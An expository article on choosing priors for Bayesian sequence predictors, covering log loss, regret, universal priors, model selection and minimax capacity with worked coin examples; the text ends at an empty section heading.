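# Choosing a prior for a Bayesian predictor or agent: what it costs against a reference, and when no prior is good enough

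## Predictors, environments, priors and regret

A Bayesian predictor forecasts by weighing possible explanations of the data. It gives each explanation an initial share of belief, and these initial shares are the prior. As observations come in, it shifts the shares towards the explanations that predicted them well. Laplace used the method to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, and versions of it are now used in statistics, data compression and machine learning.

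Bayes' rule fixes how the shares change, but somebody has to choose their starting values, usually with little to go on. A bad choice makes the forecasts worse, either for a while or forever. We can often compute how much worse, but only after deciding how to measure how bad a forecast is and what to compare it with.

### Forecasting one observation at a time

Observations $x_1, x_2, \dots$ arrive one by one from a finite set of symbols, such as heads or tails, the letters of a text, or the up and down moves of a share price. Before each observation, the predictor assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, allows each observation to depend in any way on all the earlier ones, and the sequence may even be deterministic.

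The environment is the process that produces the observations, described as a probability distribution over infinite sequences. A predictor is a rule for forecasting the next observation. Multiplying its successive forecasts gives a probability for the whole sequence. For example, if a predictor gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss and, after seeing heads, 7/12 on the second, it gives two heads in a row a probability of 7/24. Conversely, as Merhav and Feder (1998) point out in *Universal Prediction*, dividing the probability of a longer sequence by that of its beginning gives a forecast. Predictors and environments are therefore the same kind of object. The same biased coin can be the process to predict in one argument and a rival forecaster in the next, which is convenient but also causes a good deal of confusion.

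### Log loss

Write $\mu$ for the true environment, $\rho$ for a predictor and $x_{<t}$ for the observations before step $t$. The loss at step $t$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predicted from the true probabilities:

$$\sum_{a} \mu(a \mid x_{<t}) \log_2 \frac{\mu(a \mid x_{<t})}{\rho(a \mid x_{<t})}$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. The log loss $L_n(\mu,\rho)$ is the expected sum of these terms over the first $n$ steps, in bits. The sum collapses in two lines:

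$$L_n(\mu,\rho) = \mathbb{E}_\mu \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{\mu(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\rho(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

$$= \mathbb{E}_\mu \log_2 \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\mu(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\rho(x_t \mid x_{<t})} = \mathbb{E}_\mu \log_2 \frac{\mu(x_1 \dots x_n)}{\rho(x_1 \dots x_n)}$$

The total log loss of $n$ forecasts depends only on the probability that the predictor gives to the complete sequence. This is because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and the product of the forecasts is the probability of the whole sequence. The standard bounds for Bayesian predictors use this fact.

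One reason to prefer this loss is convenience, and another is its link to data compression. Merhav and Feder note that $-\log_2 \rho(x_1 \dots x_n)$ is the ideal length of a code for the sequence, so $L_n$ counts the extra bits a file takes up when its code is designed for the wrong distribution. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, add that only the true distribution minimizes this loss in expectation, and that it is the main loss for training deep neural networks. They and many others use the name "log loss" for $-\log_2 \rho(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ itself. Its expected sum exceeds $L_n$ by the randomness of the environment, which does not depend on the predictor, so the difference between two predictors is the same under either usage. A predictor's loss is infinite if it gives probability zero to something that then happens, which makes the measure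 harsh in this respect.

### The Bayesian mixture

Let $C$ be the class, the set of environments on which the prior is placed, and give each member $\nu$ a positive prior weight $w_\nu$, with the weights summing to 1. The Bayesian mixture is the weighted average

$$\xi(x_1 \dots x_n) = \sum_{\nu \in C} w_\nu \, \nu(x_1 \dots x_n)$$

Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, interprets $w_\nu$ as the initial degree of belief in $\nu$. The weights in this formula are fixed. The mixture's forecast of the next observation is also a weighted average, taken over the members' forecasts, but its weights change after each observation. A member's new weight is its old weight times the probability it gave to that observation, divided by the probability the mixture gave to it.

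Three coins land heads with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Each has a prior weight of 1/3, and the first toss is heads.

| Coin's probability of heads | Prior weight | Weight × probability | Weight after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Sum | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The third column sums to 1/2, which was the mixture's forecast for heads. Dividing each entry in that column by 1/2 gives the last column. The mixture's next forecast for heads is 1/6 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 7/12.

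If the true coin is the 3/4 coin, the first forecast has an expected regret of 0.189 bits. The second has an expected regret of 0.148 bits on average (0.088 if the first toss was heads, 0.330 if it was tails), so the total is 0.337 bits. Applying the whole-sequence formula to the four possible pairs of tosses gives the same total without any updating.

### Regret against what?

Regret is a predictor's loss minus the loss of a reference, and papers often use different references. Suppose the three-coin mixture forecasts 10,000 tosses of a coin that is not one of the three and lands heads 60% of the time.

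| Compared with | Regret of the mixture | Bits after 10,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| The true environment (the 60% coin) | $L_n(\mu,\xi)$ | about 292 |
| The best member of the class (the fair coin) | $L_n(\mu,\xi) - \min_{\nu \in C} L_n(\mu,\nu)$ | about 1.6 |
| A reference predictor $\rho$ that always gives heads 65% | $L_n(\mu,\xi) - L_n(\mu,\rho)$ | about 214 |

The total loss in the top row, which keeps growing by 0.029 bits a toss, is a poor measure of this prior. The fair coin, the closest member of the class to the truth, already loses 290.5 of the 292 bits. The remaining 1.6 bits come from not knowing in advance which of the three coins to back, and only they depend much on the prior. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, define regret this way, as the divergence of the predictor from the truth minus the divergence of the nearest member of the class. When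 the truth is itself in the class, the second divergence is zero, so regret equals the total loss.

The bottom row of the table measures loss against a reference predictor, which is a fixed rule from inside or outside the class and need not be especially good. Ryabko (2018), in *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors*, asks whether some prior on the class can match such a rule on every environment in the class at every time step. This matters because in many applications the loss against the truth grows steadily whatever one does. For example, nobody expects to learn the exact probabilities of share prices or of the next letter in a book. In such applications, we learn little about the prior from a large loss against the truth, but we have reason to look for a better prior if the loss is large against a rule that somebody could have used.

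### Whether the truth is in the class

In the realizable case, the true environment belongs to $C$, and the predictor must forecast well no matter which member it is. In the non-realizable case, the data may come from anywhere, and the members of $C$ serve only as competitors. The first case is also called well-specified, and the second agnostic or misspecified.

*Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) describes a simple method for making yes-or-no predictions from a finite list of deterministic hypotheses. The predictor guesses with the majority of the hypotheses that have been right so far and removes every one that errs. Each wrong guess removes at least half the remaining list, so 1,024 hypotheses allow at most ten mistakes, provided that one of them is true. If none is true, a single odd observation can remove the best hypothesis,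 and the guarantee no longer holds. A Bayesian mixture of coins is more robust because one surprising toss lowers a coin's weight without removing it.

Some assumptions about the data are weaker than "the truth is in the class" but stronger than "anything may happen". Feder and Polyanskiy (2021), in *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification*, keep one formula for regret against the best member of the class and vary only the assumption about the data: they come from a member of the class, they are independent draws from any single distribution, or they can be any sequence at all. If every member of the class generates independent draws from one distribution, each assumption allows everything the previous one did, so the lowest regret a predictor can guarantee never falls as the assumption weakens. How much it rises depends on the class.

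Hutter gives two cases in which the usual guarantees for the mixture still hold, in slightly altered form, when the truth lies outside the class. In one, the truth is a weighted average of members, as when somebody secretly picks one of the three coins at random and then keeps tossing it. In the other, the total divergence between the truth and some member stays below a fixed bound however long the sequence runs. The 60% coin fails the second condition because its total divergence from the fair coin grows with every toss.

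A misspecified prior gives the true environment zero weight, and updating can't change this because it only multiplies weights. A poorly chosen prior includes the true environment but gives it little weight, or gives too much to harmful alternatives. A predictor can often recover from a poorly chosen prior as it sees more data. Suppose the 3/4 coin is the true one and starts with a weight of 1/1000, while the fair coin has the rest. The true coin starts about ten bits behind and gains 0.189 bits per toss on average, so the two should have equal weight after about 53 tosses.

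The literature does not always follow this usage. Jeon and Van Roy call a prior misspecified whenever it differs from the distribution that the unknown quantity was drawn from, even if it rules nothing out. Work on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward, uses the word in the same sense. A theorem about "misspecified priors" may therefore concern a prior that excludes the truth or one that is only slightly inaccurate, and a reader has to check which.

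### Why some assumption is unavoidable

The class is needed because no predictor does well on everything. For any predictor, we can build a sequence of heads and tails on which it does badly. At each step, we make the next observation the side that the predictor gave the lower probability, or heads if the two are equal. The observed side then never has a forecast above 1/2, so the predictor loses at least one bit at every step, and at least $n$ bits after $n$ steps. A predictor that always forecasts 1/2 loses exactly $n$ bits on every sequence of $n$ heads and tails, so no predictor can guarantee a smaller loss than that.

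One can work out the whole bad sequence beforehand, without a live opponent, because the past determines each of the predictor's forecasts. An environment that gives this sequence probability 1 is legitimate. Ryabko proves the same for larger alphabets, where the loss at each step is at least the logarithm of the number of symbols. An older result is even worse for predictors that must commit to a definite guess. Wu and colleagues credit Thomas Cover with showing in 1965 that every such rule can be wrong every time.

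The bad sequence for the three-coin mixture alternates heads and tails forever. The pattern is simple, but the mixture cannot learn it because each coin in its class gives heads the same probability on every toss. It loses slightly more than one bit per toss. Regret is attractive because it can stay small even when loss is large. Here, the mixture's regret against the best of the three coins never exceeds 1.6 bits, since the fair coin also loses one bit per toss.

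Regret also requires a limit on the competitors. Merhav and Feder observe that for any given sequence, some predictor turns out in hindsight to have predicted every symbol correctly. If the class includes all such predictors, its best member always has zero loss, so keeping regret low is as hopeless as keeping loss low.

### What to settle before choosing a prior

The first decision is therefore which class to use and what role its members play. If they are candidates for the truth, the chooser should worry about what the class leaves out. If they are only competitors, an omission matters less, but low regret may mean only that the predictor does nearly as well as poor forecasters. This decision should determine which comparison is used.

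Whether the problem is solvable can depend on the loss. Total variation distance is the largest gap between true and predicted probabilities over all future events, however remote. Ryabko's book shows that no predictor can learn every biased coin under this measure. Each bias makes its own long-run frequency of heads certain, there are uncountably many biases, and no single distribution can give positive probability to all those separate sets of sequences. Under log loss averaged over time, the same class is easy to learn. Merhav and Feder show that decisions based on a predictor with small log loss per step are also nearly optimal for any bounded loss, with an excess loss that shrinks with the square root of the log loss per step.

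Merhav and Feder point out that the prior with the best worst case over 100 observations generally differs from the best one over 10,000, so a chooser who does not know when the forecasting will stop needs a prior that performs well at every length. Ryabko warns in the 2018 paper that trying to build one by averaging the best predictors for each length may produce the worst possible predictor overall.

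Last, the chooser has to know whether the forecasts or decisions affect what comes next. Everything above assumes that they do not, and that the data eventually correct a bad prior. An agent that acts may never see the data that would correct its prior. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives a bandit example over $T$ rounds in which the prior gives each risky option only a $1/T^2$ probability of being the good one. The agent almost never tries a risky option, so when one of them is good, the agent keeps losing a constant amount of reward per round.

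## Working out what a given prior costs

If we drop every term of the Bayesian mixture except the one for a member $\nu$, the sum can only shrink, because no term is negative:

$$\xi(x_1 \dots x_n) \ge w_\nu \, \nu(x_1 \dots x_n)$$

Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\xi(x_1 \dots x_n)} \le \log_2 \frac{1}{\nu(x_1 \dots x_n)} + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_\nu}$$

So the mixture needs at most $\log_2(1/w_\nu)$ bits more than $\nu$ to encode the data. This holds for every sequence and every length, and therefore also on average, whatever environment $\mu$ produces the data:

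$$L_n(\mu,\xi) \le L_n(\mu,\nu) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_\nu}$$

If $\nu$ is the true environment, the first term on the right is zero, so the loss is at most $\log_2(1/w_\nu)$. Ryabko warns that the inequality takes some getting used to, because the constant does not depend on the source of the data or on how the weights have changed since the start.

| Prior weight of the member | Most the mixture can lose to it | Per step over 1,000 steps | Per step over 1,000,000 steps |
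|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 1/1000 | 9.97 bits | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 100 bits | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

Halving a member's weight adds at most one bit to the predictor's total log loss, however long the sequence is. So a predictor can recover from a poorly chosen prior, such as the one that gave the true 3/4 coin a weight of only 1/1000. With that prior, its total loss is at most about ten bits more than if it had predicted with the true coin from the start, which can still matter on a short sequence.

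The mixture's regret against $\nu$ reaches its upper bound only if $\nu$ ends up as the only member that still explains the data. The three-coin mixture was nearing this case when its regret against the fair coin approached $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. If several members make similar forecasts, their weights add up. A thousand near-copies of one coin, each with a weight of 1/1000, lead to hardly more regret than a single coin with a weight of 1. Anyone judging a prior should therefore look at the total weight of the members that would forecast well, not only the weight of the best one.

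### Weights that prevent learning

An infinite list of members cannot have equal weights, so the weights have to fall along the list, and how fast they fall can determine whether the predictor learns at all. In an example of Ryabko's, member $k$ outputs $k$ zeros and then ones forever, for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, and the true sequence is all zeros. No member produces that sequence, but every member from number $n$ onwards matches its first $n$ steps. The mixture's probability for $n$ zeros is therefore the total weight of those members.

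| Weight of member $k$ | Total weight from member 1,000 on | Loss after 1,000 zeros | Next forecast for a one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$ | 0.0006 | 10.7 bits | about 1/1000 |
| $2^{-k}$ | $2^{-999}$ | 999 bits | 1/2 |

With the weights $2^{-k}$, the member that is about to switch to ones always has as much weight as all the later members together. The mixture therefore forecasts 1/2 after every run of zeros, however long, and loses one bit at every step except the first. With weights proportional to $1/k^2$, the later members together have far more weight than the next one to switch, so the loss grows only like $\log n$. The basic bound applied to member 1,000 alone gives 20.6 bits, but the actual loss is about half that because all the later members predict the zeros too.

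We can repair either prior by adding the all-zero sequence to the class with a weight of 1/2 and halving the other weights. The predictor's total log loss is then at most one bit on the all-zero sequence, and its loss on any other sequence rises by at most one bit. But this requires somebody to think of the missing sequence.

Without such foresight, slowly falling weights are safer. Ryabko's proofs use weights proportional to $1/(k \log^2 k)$, which give the millionth member a penalty of about 30 bits, compared with 41 under $1/k^2$ and a million under $2^{-k}$. Any weighting must give at least one of a million members a millionth of the weight or less, and so a penalty of at least 19.9 bits, which leaves little room for improvement.

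### Priors on a coin's bias

If we spread the prior evenly over all possible biases of a coin, every single bias has weight zero and $\log_2(1/w)$ is infinite. The bound survives if we apply it to a whole group of members. Suppose the group has total prior weight $W$, and each of its members loses at most $\varepsilon$ bits per step against the truth. Then

$$L_n(\mu,\xi) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{W} + \varepsilon n$$

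because an average of predictors never loses more than those predictors lose on average. Ryabko uses the one-member version to show that a prior on the rational biases alone is enough to learn every coin. Some rational bias lies as close as we like to the true one, and its fixed cost, spread over $n$ steps, shrinks to nothing.

The group version also shows how fast the cost grows. After $n$ tosses of a coin whose bias is well away from 0 and 1, any bias within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the true one predicts almost as well, losing only a few more bits in total. An even prior gives that interval a weight of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the cost is about $\log_2 \sqrt{n} = \tfrac12 \log_2 n$. Hutter's explanation is that $n$ tosses determine the bias to about $\tfrac12 \log_2 n$ binary digits, and the predictor loses roughly one bit for each. With $d$ unknown parameters, the cost grows like $\tfrac{d}{2}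 \log_2 n$.

Two priors on the bias lead to simple forecasting rules. Let $h$ be the number of ones among the first $n$ observations. The uniform prior gives Laplace's rule, which forecasts a one with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$. The Jeffreys prior has density $1/(\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)})$ at bias $\theta$, which puts extra weight near 0 and 1. It gives the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, which forecasts a one with probability $(h+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$. Koolen (2026), in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 13*, gives both rules' worst-case regrets against the best coin in hindsight. For 1,000 observations, these come to 9.97 bits for Laplace's rule and at most 5.98 bits for the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule. The exact regrets on two sequences are as follows.

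| Rule | 500 zeros and 500 ones | 1,000 zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 4.66 bits | 9.97 bits |
| Krichevsky–Trofimov | 5.31 bits | 5.81 bits |

On the constant sequence of $n$ zeros, the best coin always lands on zero, and another coin does nearly as well only if its probability of landing on one is within about $1/n$ of zero, rather than $1/\sqrt{n}$. The even prior gives this interval a weight of about $1/n$, so Laplace's rule loses the full $\log_2 n$ bits relative to the best coin. The Jeffreys prior gives it a weight of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, which reduces the loss to $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits plus a constant. On the balanced sequence, however, the Jeffreys prior loses about 0.65 bits more than the even prior.

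Laplace's own example, the sunrise, is a constant sequence. Over five thousand years of daily sunrises, Laplace's rule loses 20.8 bits and the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule loses 11.2. Someone who seriously suspects that the sun always rises can give that hypothesis a quarter of the prior weight and lose at most two bits. The next section covers which prior has the best worst case over all coins.

The table compares each rule with the coin that fits the sequence best in hindsight, which always does a little better than the true coin. If the data come from a fair coin, Laplace's rule loses only about 3.9 bits to that coin in expectation over 1,000 tosses, according to Hutter's more exact formula for independent draws.

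The extra loss from learning each parameter adds up when there are many. A Markov model with a memory of ten binary symbols has 1,024 separate biases, one for each possible recent past. By Koolen's estimate for such models, learning them all adds about 10,200 bits of loss over a million observations, or 0.01 bits per step. Over a thousand observations the same formula gives 5,100 bits, more than the 1,000 bits lost by guessing 1/2 every time. Not knowing the length of the memory adds much less. If we mix Bayesian predictors for memories of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, with weights proportional to $1/k^2$, the mixture loses at most 7.4 bits more than the predictor for length ten.

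### The universal prior

Someone choosing a prior may want a class that includes every environment a computer could describe. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in the 1960s, and Leonid Levin gave it the form used here. The class contains every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, ever more closely. The weight of an environment $\nu$ is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. By the basic bound, the mixture loses at most $K(\mu)$ bits, so it loses at most 300 bits in an environment with a 300-bit program.

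For a computable sequence without randomness, the bound on the total loss in bits also bounds the number of wrong guesses. Suppose we always guess the symbol with the highest probability under the mixture. Whenever we guess wrong, the true symbol had a probability of at most 1/2, so it added at least one bit to the loss. If the total loss is at most 300 bits, we therefore make at most 300 mistakes. Hutter shows that this kind of bound can't be improved in general, because for any guessing rule, a class containing all $2^n$ patterns of $n$ binary symbols includes one on which the rule is wrong $n$ times.

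A program's length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal machine, which can run programs for any other machine. Suppose machine $U$ can imitate machine $V$ after reading a $c$-bit preamble. Adding the preamble to any program for $V$ gives a program for $U$ that is $c$ bits longer, so each environment's weight under $U$ is at least $2^{-c}$ times its weight under $V$. The mixture based on $U$ therefore loses at most $c$ bits more than the one based on $V$, on any data of any length. Such results are called invariance theorems.

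The constant can be large. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that a predictor isn't guaranteed to make fewer than $m$ mistakes on a sequence whose shortest program is longer than $m$ bits. Someone could design a machine on which every program is longer than 1,000 bits, and the theorem would then give no guarantee about the first 1,000 guesses made with its prior, or they could design one on which a favourite environment has a one-bit program. Leike and Hutter saw no way yet to decide which machine is the natural one, and they prove that no invariance theorem holds for agents, whose actions affect what they observe.

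Hutter defends the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ by arguing that no other weights that a short program can generate improve the bounds by more than a constant. He concedes that this is partly circular, because restricting the choice to short programs already assumes a preference for simplicity. He also warns that the constant may be unacceptably large. No program can compute the universal mixture exactly, so it is better used as a standard of comparison than as a working prior, but giving less weight to hypotheses with longer descriptions also works for smaller classes.

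### From bits to decisions

Many people use forecasts to make decisions, and care more about the decisions than about the bits. Hutter's example is the choice between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella brings a loss of 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one, while sunglasses bring 0 and 1. The umbrella is the better choice when the probability of rain exceeds 1/8, so a forecast error matters only if it puts the forecast on the wrong side of 1/8.

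Suppose every decision brings a loss between 0 and 1. Let $A_\mu$ be the expected total loss over $n$ decisions of somebody who knows the true probabilities, and $A_\xi$ that of somebody who always takes the best action according to the mixture. Let $D$ be the mixture's log loss in natural units, that is, the number of bits times 0.693. Hutter's bound is

$$A_\xi - A_\mu \le D + \sqrt{4 A_\mu D + D^2}$$

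Since $D$ is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, we can work out how much loss a given weight may cause in decisions. The last column of the table below refers to a betting game. Each round, a dealer uses a hidden rule to choose which of two dice to throw. One die has four white faces and two black, and the other has the reverse. The player stakes $3 on a colour and gets $5 back if it comes up, so a player who knew the rule would earn 33 cents a round on average.

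| Prior weight of the truth | Most extra loss if $A_\mu = 0$ | Most extra loss if $A_\mu = 100$ | Rounds by which the player is in profit, in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.4 | 17.4 | 229 |
| 1/1000 | 13.8 | 59.9 | 2,280 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 138.6 | 249.7 | 22,874 |

If even the informed decision maker keeps losing, the extra loss grows without limit, but only like the square root of the informed decision maker's loss, so the excess per decision goes to zero. Hutter shows that no predictor can improve on the bound by more than a factor of two without further assumptions about the losses or the class. One such assumption is that the true probabilities stay a fixed distance from the point where the best action changes. When the loss counts wrong guesses of a binary symbol, this assumption keeps the total excess finite, however long the decisions continue.

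All this assumes that the decisions don't affect the data. Taking an umbrella does not change the weather, and the player sees the colour of the die whatever the bet was.

### Mixing or selecting

Keeping a weighted average of many models is often too expensive, and a common shortcut is to select a single one. The usual rule picks the member with the largest product of prior weight and probability of the data. In terms of description length, this is the member that minimizes

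$$\log_2 \frac{1}{w_\nu} + \log_2 \frac{1}{\nu(x_1 \dots x_n)}$$

or the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data with its help. The predictor then forecasts with this member alone and selects again after the next observation. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, note that many standard methods, such as training a neural network with a penalty against overfitting, amount to approximations of this rule.

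Selection can produce far more error than mixing. Poland and Hutter measure error by summing the squared differences between true and predicted probabilities over all steps. The expected total is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ for the mixture but can be of order $1/w_\mu$ for selection, even if every member is a simple coin.

For example, suppose the truth is the all-zero sequence and it has 999 rivals, with a prior weight of 1/1000 on each of the 1,000 members. Rival number $i$ also forecasts zeros with certainty, except at step $i$, where it gives each symbol a probability of 1/2. Just before step $i$, that rival has the same posterior weight as the truth, so a selector that breaks ties badly will use it for the one step where its forecast is worse. This happens 999 times, once for each rival.

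| | Total squared error | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting one member | 499.5 | 999 bits |
| Bayesian mixture | 0.001 | 1 bit |

The selector must make the same mistakes even without ties if the rivals have very slightly more weight than the truth, in descending order. The mixture's predictions are barely affected, because at each step only about one member in a thousand gives a bad forecast.

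In practice nobody finds the exact minimum either. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, asked in June 2026 how much inaccuracy selection can tolerate. They multiply the first term of the score, the description length of the model, by a factor $\lambda$, and let the selector choose any member whose score is within $C$ bits of the minimum. If the class is countable, the truth belongs to it and $\lambda$ is at least 1, then

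$$\text{expected total squared error} \le \frac{336 \, \lambda \, 2^{C/\lambda}}{w_\mu}$$

This guarantees that the forecasts converge to the truth, but the bound is very large. If the true environment has a weight of $2^{-100}$, the mixture's total squared error is at most 69, while the bound for selection is a 33-digit number. That bound can't be improved much in general, because for any weight and any slack, Li and colleagues construct a class on which some permitted selector comes within a constant factor of it, apart from a small correction. These classes are designed to be difficult, and selection may do much better on an ordinary problem.

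The formula is also useful when the search may miss the minimum. If the search could be off by ten bits, the factor $\lambda \, 2^{C/\lambda}$ is 1,024 at $\lambda = 1$ but only about 19 at $\lambda = 7$. Penalizing complex models more heavily than Bayes' rule does is then a precaution with little downside.

Outside these conditions, the guarantee fails. Li and colleagues give two counterexamples, both with the class of all computable environments, weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ and data from a fair coin. The first has $\lambda$ below 1. Memorizing $n$ random tosses takes a program of about $n$ bits, but the score gives those bits less than full weight. A model that has memorized the past and predicts the next toss with certainty stays within a fixed number of bits of the best score, and a selector may choose such a model every time. The selector then has a squared error of 1/2 at every step.

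In the second counterexample, the slack is a percentage of the score instead of a fixed number of bits, so it grows with the data. With a tolerance of 1%, a model that gives heads a 55% probability uses only 1.007 bits per toss to describe a fair coin's results, so it stays permissible however much data there is. No value of $\lambda$ fixes this. Both counterexamples show that the criterion permits a bad selector, not that a given training method would behave like one. But a developer who knows only that the search came within 1% of the best score has no guarantee that it wouldn't.

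### Priors that never learn

If the prior gives positive weight to the true environment itself, the basic bound makes the total loss finite, which rules out lasting failure. No prior can give positive weight to every member of a very large class, such as all probability distributions on the integers. David Freedman and Persi Diaconis showed that in such a class a Bayesian may fail to learn the truth however much data it sees, even with a prior that looks reasonable.

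Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, ask whether a prior over distributions on the integers is consistent, which means that the updated weights concentrate around the true distribution as independent observations come in. They start with a tail-free prior, which divides the probability among the integers in stages and chooses each split independently of the earlier ones. This prior is consistent, but mixing it with a single fixed distribution that has positive weight may make the result inconsistent.

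Adding the fixed distribution can do this much harm without violating the basic bound, because the tail-free prior must already have been forecasting badly in terms of log loss. If each part has a weight of 1/2, the mixture can lose at most one bit more than the tail-free prior alone. The fixed distribution is wrong and loses a constant number of bits per step, so it can keep its weight only if the tail-free part has repeatedly lost about as much. With infinitely many possible observations, a predictor's estimates can approach the truth while it still loses many bits on rare integers. A prior can therefore do well on either log loss or consistency and fail on the other.

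The same trouble arises outside the integers. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) gives fairly natural examples in which the shape of a distribution is unknown and the Bayesian estimate of its centre does not converge to the true centre. Even the Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for an unknown distribution, can fail in this way if it is used "too aggressively".

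Their later paper *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (1998) shows how much can depend on details inside the prior. Each subject has an infinite list of yes-or-no characteristics, and the task is to learn how the average of some measurement depends on them. The prior is a weighted mixture of models, where the $k$-th model uses only the first $k$ characteristics. If the prior within each model is a standard normal distribution, the estimates are consistent whatever the true relationship is, provided that infinitely many of the models have positive weight. If the priors within the models are flat, which may look more cautious, "inconsistency is the rule".

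For log loss, the group bound gives a test for a prior. If, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the members that lose at most $\varepsilon$ bits per step against the truth have positive total weight, then the mixture's loss per step goes to zero. Laplace's prior passes this test for every coin. In Ryabko's example, the all-zero sequence fails it, because each member eventually assigns probability 0 to a zero and so has infinite loss. A prior can fail the test and still learn, as the version of this example with slowly falling weights does. It can also pass without being consistent, because the updated weights may stay spread over wrong environments whose errors cancel out in the average forecast.

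## Finding the best prior for a class of environments

Previously, we started from a prior and calculated its loss. We can also start from the class $C$ and look for the prior with the smallest worst-case loss over the class. If we know the number of steps $n$ in advance, information theory gives a complete solution to this problem.

### The best prior for a known number of steps

Take any prior $w$ on the class, with Bayesian mixture $\xi$, and average the mixture's loss over the members according to their prior weights:

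$$I_n(w) = \sum_{\nu \in C} w_\nu \, L_n(\nu,\xi)$$

This average is the mutual information between the environment and the data. It equals the number of bits by which $n$ observations reduce, on average, our uncertainty about which member produced them. A communication engineer would regard the class as a noisy channel: a sender chooses a member, and a receiver tries to work out which one from its $n$ observations. The capacity of the channel, $C_n$, is the largest value of $I_n(w)$ over all priors. The redundancy–capacity theorem equates it with the minimax loss:

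$$\min_{\rho} \max_{\mu \in C} L_n(\mu,\rho) = \max_{w} I_n(w) = C_n$$

The predictor with the smallest worst-case loss is the Bayesian mixture whose prior attains the capacity (Fogel and Feder, 2025, *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss*). Log loss is called "redundancy" in data compression, and *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* (2026) traces minimax redundancy to a 1973 paper by Davisson. Later that decade, Robert Gallager and Boris Ryabko (not Daniil Ryabko, who wrote the book on mixture predictors) proved that minimax redundancy equals the capacity.

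It may seem odd that the safest prior is also the one under which there is most to learn. The explanation is an identity that holds for every predictor $\rho$:

$$\sum_{\nu \in C} w_\nu \, L_n(\nu,\rho) = I_n(w) + L_n(\xi,\rho)$$

The last term is the loss of $\rho$ when the mixture itself produces the data, and it is never negative. So every predictor has an average loss of at least $I_n(w)$, and its worst loss is at least its average. Every prior $w$ therefore gives a lower bound, $I_n(w)$, on the minimax loss. Now take the prior with the largest bound. If its mixture's loss on some member of the class were above the average, we could raise the bound by moving a little weight to that member, but no prior has a larger bound. So the mixture's loss on every member is at most the average, and its worst loss equals the bound.

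The argument also gives a quick test for any prior. The minimax loss lies between the average loss and the worst loss of the prior's mixture, so if these two are close, searching for a better prior is hardly worth the effort.

### An example with two coins

A coin is either fair or two-headed, and we have to forecast one toss. If we forecast heads with probability $p$, then compared with a forecaster who knows which coin it is, we lose $\log_2(1/p)$ bits if the coin is two-headed and an average of $\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{2p} + \tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$ bits if it is fair. Above $p = 1/2$, raising $p$ lowers the first loss and raises the second, so the larger loss is smallest when the two are equal. Setting them equal gives $p = 4(1-p)$, or $p = 4/5$. A prior weight of $w$ on the two-headed coin produces the forecast $(1+w)/2$, so the prior that minimizes the worst-case loss gives that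 coin weight 3/5.

| Weight of the two-headed coin | Forecast for heads | Loss if two-headed | Loss if fair | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 3/5 | 4/5 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| 3/4 | 7/8 | 0.193 | 0.596 | 0.294 |

With the best weights, we start with 0.971 bits of uncertainty about the coin, and the toss leaves 0.649 bits on average. The difference is again 0.322 bits. With two tosses, the best weight on the two-headed coin falls to 0.572 and the capacity rises to 0.558 bits. With ten, the weight is 0.501 and the capacity is 0.994 bits. The capacity can't exceed one bit because there are only two coins to tell apart.

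For larger classes, a computer can find the weights by repeatedly multiplying each member's weight by 2 to the power of that member's current loss, then rescaling the weights to sum to 1. If the weights start equal, the two-headed coin's weight rises to 0.536, then 0.559, and on towards 0.6. *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (2026) cites Arimoto and Blahut, who each published an algorithm for computing capacity in 1972. Each round of multiplying and rescaling requires the losses over all possible sequences of length $n$, and there are far too many sequences unless something simple, like the number of heads, summarizes them.

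### The best prior for all coins

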